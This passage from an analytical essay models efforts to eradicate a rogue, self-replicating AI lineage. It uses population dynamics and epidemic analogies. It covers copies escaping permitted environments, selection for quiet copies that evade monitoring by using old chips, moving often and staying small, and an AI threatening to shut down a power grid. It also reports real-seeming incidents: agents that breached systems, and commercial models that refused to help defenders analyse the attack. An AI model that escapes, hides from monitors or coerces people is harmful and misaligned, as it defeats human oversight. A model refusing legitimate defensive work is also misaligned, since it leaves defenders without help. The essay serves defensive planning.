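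The formula treats all copies as equally easy to find, but defenders would delete the careless ones first, so the eight survivors would be unusually good at hiding. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, compares this with chemotherapy that shrinks a tumour but leaves the drug-tolerant cells that cause a relapse. A second campaign against the regrown lineage would probably start with a lower $m$.

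Growth may also depend on numbers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers to start more agents. In each round, the population loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members, and a joint break-in succeeds with probability $p(N)$, adding $\kappa$ new agents per member. The population grows only if

$$p(N) > \frac{\mu}{\kappa}$$

If a population of agents loses 5 percent of its members per round and each success increases its size by half, its attempts must succeed more than 10 percent of the time for it to grow. Larger groups can divide the work and share discoveries, so their chance of success may be higher. A population may then have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. This could help tired defenders, because eight survivors might be too few to recover even after the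 search ended. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not estimate the critical size for real agents. They assume that the loss rate stays constant, but suggest that larger populations might be easier to detect.

New copies may also keep escaping. In one of Cadotte's examples, a company lets coding agents copy themselves, and a small fraction start running outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes these quickly enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every escaped lineage dies out. But if each leaves an average of half a successor and ten more escape every generation, there will be about 20 escaped copies at any time. If the company doubles its authorised population, the number of escaped copies will rise to about 40. Even if defenders eliminated every lineage they found, they would have to continue for as long as new copies kept escaping.

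Changing tactics can backfire too. Cadotte shows mathematically that alternating between two sets of controls can make a population double every generation, even when either set would drive it extinct if applied continuously. Something similar could happen with a rogue AI if searches of cloud servers drove its copies onto home computers, searches of home computers drove them back, and the copies multiplied with each move.

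The most hopeful possibility left out is that some effort may persist. If a permanent agency kept removing copies at a rate above 0.023 a day, the lineage in the first example would keep shrinking after the public lost interest. This is plausible because Peters and Hogwood found that government activity stays higher after a peak than before it. The agency would still have to spend its time on the AI.

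### Selection for copies that stay quiet

All this assumes that the lineage does something bad enough to start a mobilization. If governments hunt only destructive lineages, mild ones will outlast the destructive ones and the stakes asymmetry will return. In Cadotte's model, selection can change a population's average behaviour even if no individual agent changes, because some kinds of agent leave more descendants than others.

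Viruses face a comparable pressure when doctors isolate people who look ill. *Modeling the evolution of SARS-CoV-2 under non-pharmaceutical interventions and testing* explores the possibility that testing and isolation favour milder strains, because people without symptoms rarely get tested and keep meeting others. But those people also seem to be less infectious, and if mildness reduces transmission enough, the more virulent strain can still outcompete the milder one.

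The same trade-off might limit a quiet AI. Suppose noisy copies double every 30 days and quiet ones every 60, because the quiet ones steal less computing power and take fewer risks. The noisy copies will outnumber the quiet ones unless defenders remove an extra 1.2 percent of the noisy copies a day. Routine policing that catches only noisy copies can therefore let the quiet ones take over.

Copies can also respond to pursuit by spreading faster. *Isolation may select for earlier and higher peak viral load* suggests that isolating patients can favour variants whose infectiousness peaks earlier and higher, so that much of the transmission happens before isolation begins. An AI lineage under the same pressure might copy itself rapidly and do its damage later.

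Even a population of mild copies can do great harm. *Intermediate levels of asymptomatic transmission can lead to the highest epidemic fatalities* found in simplified models that infections without symptoms can benefit many of the people who have them but cause more deaths overall, because the disease spreads further. For an AI, suppose a government ignores visible harm below $100 million a year and each copy steals $10,000 worth of computing a year. Up to 10,000 copies can stay below the threshold. If selection makes each copy a tenth as harmful, up to 100,000 can. The threshold limits the total harm a lineage can do openly, but not how large it can become or what it could do if it stopped hiding.

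Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July breach, warns in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". Selection for quiet copies is one way that could happen.

### Accidents, rivals and better monitoring

A quiet lineage can still make mistakes, and it becomes harder to hide as it grows. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident that people notice, a lineage of 1,000 copies has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such accident that year, and a lineage of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. But someone must also recognise the cause, which OpenAI's staff did not do when agents crashed an internal service on 4 July.

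Competition gives copies another reason to misbehave. Restraint protects the whole lineage from a crackdown, but a copy that steals more computing power can reproduce faster. This is a free-rider problem among the AIs, and it would be worse between lineages from different developers that competed for the same chips. Identical copies with a shared long-term plan might avoid it by punishing those that took too much. I therefore expect competition to expose a loose population of varied agents sooner than a single well-coordinated AI.

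The most dependable remedy is monitoring for copies of the AI instead of damage, just as tests can find infected people who feel well. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* estimates that even if every patient with symptoms had isolated immediately, more than a quarter of the population would still have caught the disease. The chip tracking and identity checks that Barnett and colleagues discuss would help against a rogue AI, as would checking for the processing patterns of large models on machines that should not be running them.

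Monitoring would also select for copies that could evade it. But a copy that uses only old chips, moves often and keeps its computations small will usually grow more slowly and do less reasoning. The objection is persuasive where governments wait for visible harm, but much weaker where they search routinely and cloud companies have to cooperate.

### Would the AI fight harder?

Mobilization could also raise the stakes for the AI. A raid on one of fifty clusters threatens a fiftieth of the lineage, but a worldwide search threatens all of it. Under the effort formula, with $k$ and $c$ equal to 1, that fiftyfold rise in stakes would justify about four extra units of effort. How the AI used that effort would matter more than the amount. An AI that had planned to wait might attack while it still could, or threaten to shut down a power grid if the search continued.

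An attack would also help investigators find the AI and would remove any doubt about the need to stop it, so a lineage that could hide well might prefer to stay hidden. And a system as persistent as the July agents may already be trying about as hard as it can before anyone hunts it.

Defenders could reduce the danger by secretly locating as many copies as possible and then removing them all at the same time. In the first example of the fatigue model, the lineage would grow by 26 percent during ten days of secret preparation, but if the preparation raised $m$ from 0.10 to 0.12, the lowest expected number of copies would still fall from 0.17 to about 0.01. Secret preparation is a poor choice if the AI is already causing deaths, or if so many organisations have to take part that the AI will probably find out.

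### Hunting an AI with the AI switched off

Defenders increasingly use AI themselves, as Hugging Face's staff did in July. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the incident tested the hope that friendly AI would protect people from rogue AI, and that this hope "came up short". This judgement seems too harsh for Hugging Face's systems, which detected the attack, but fair for the commercial models that refused to help analyse it.

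Suppose a broad shutdown of AI services deprived defenders of such tools and so halved the removal rate, as in the last row of the table. If the shutdown also halved the lineage's growth rate by leaving it fewer places to run, the lowest expected number would be eight, the same as if $T$ had been halved. For defenders to do as well as without the shutdown, it would have to cut the lineage's growth by about 93 percent. These figures leave out the running copies that the shutdown itself would stop, which could be most of them, but also the stored copies that could start again later.

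A shutdown would probably shorten $T$ too. Hospitals, banks and software companies that had built their work around AI would press to end the shutdown early, and their employees might no longer know how to do the work without AI. *Revisiting Downs' Issue-Attention Cycle* (Petersen, 2010) uses Downs's model to explain why policymakers look for simple solutions to problems like terrorism and why the public supports them. Switching off all AI is a simple solution, but it might be popular only briefly.

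Defenders could keep the shutdown going for longer if they reserved some computing power in advance, on isolated machines, for trusted models that ran essential services and helped search for rogue copies. They would have to guard those machines closely, because any rogue copy that got onto them would survive the shutdown.
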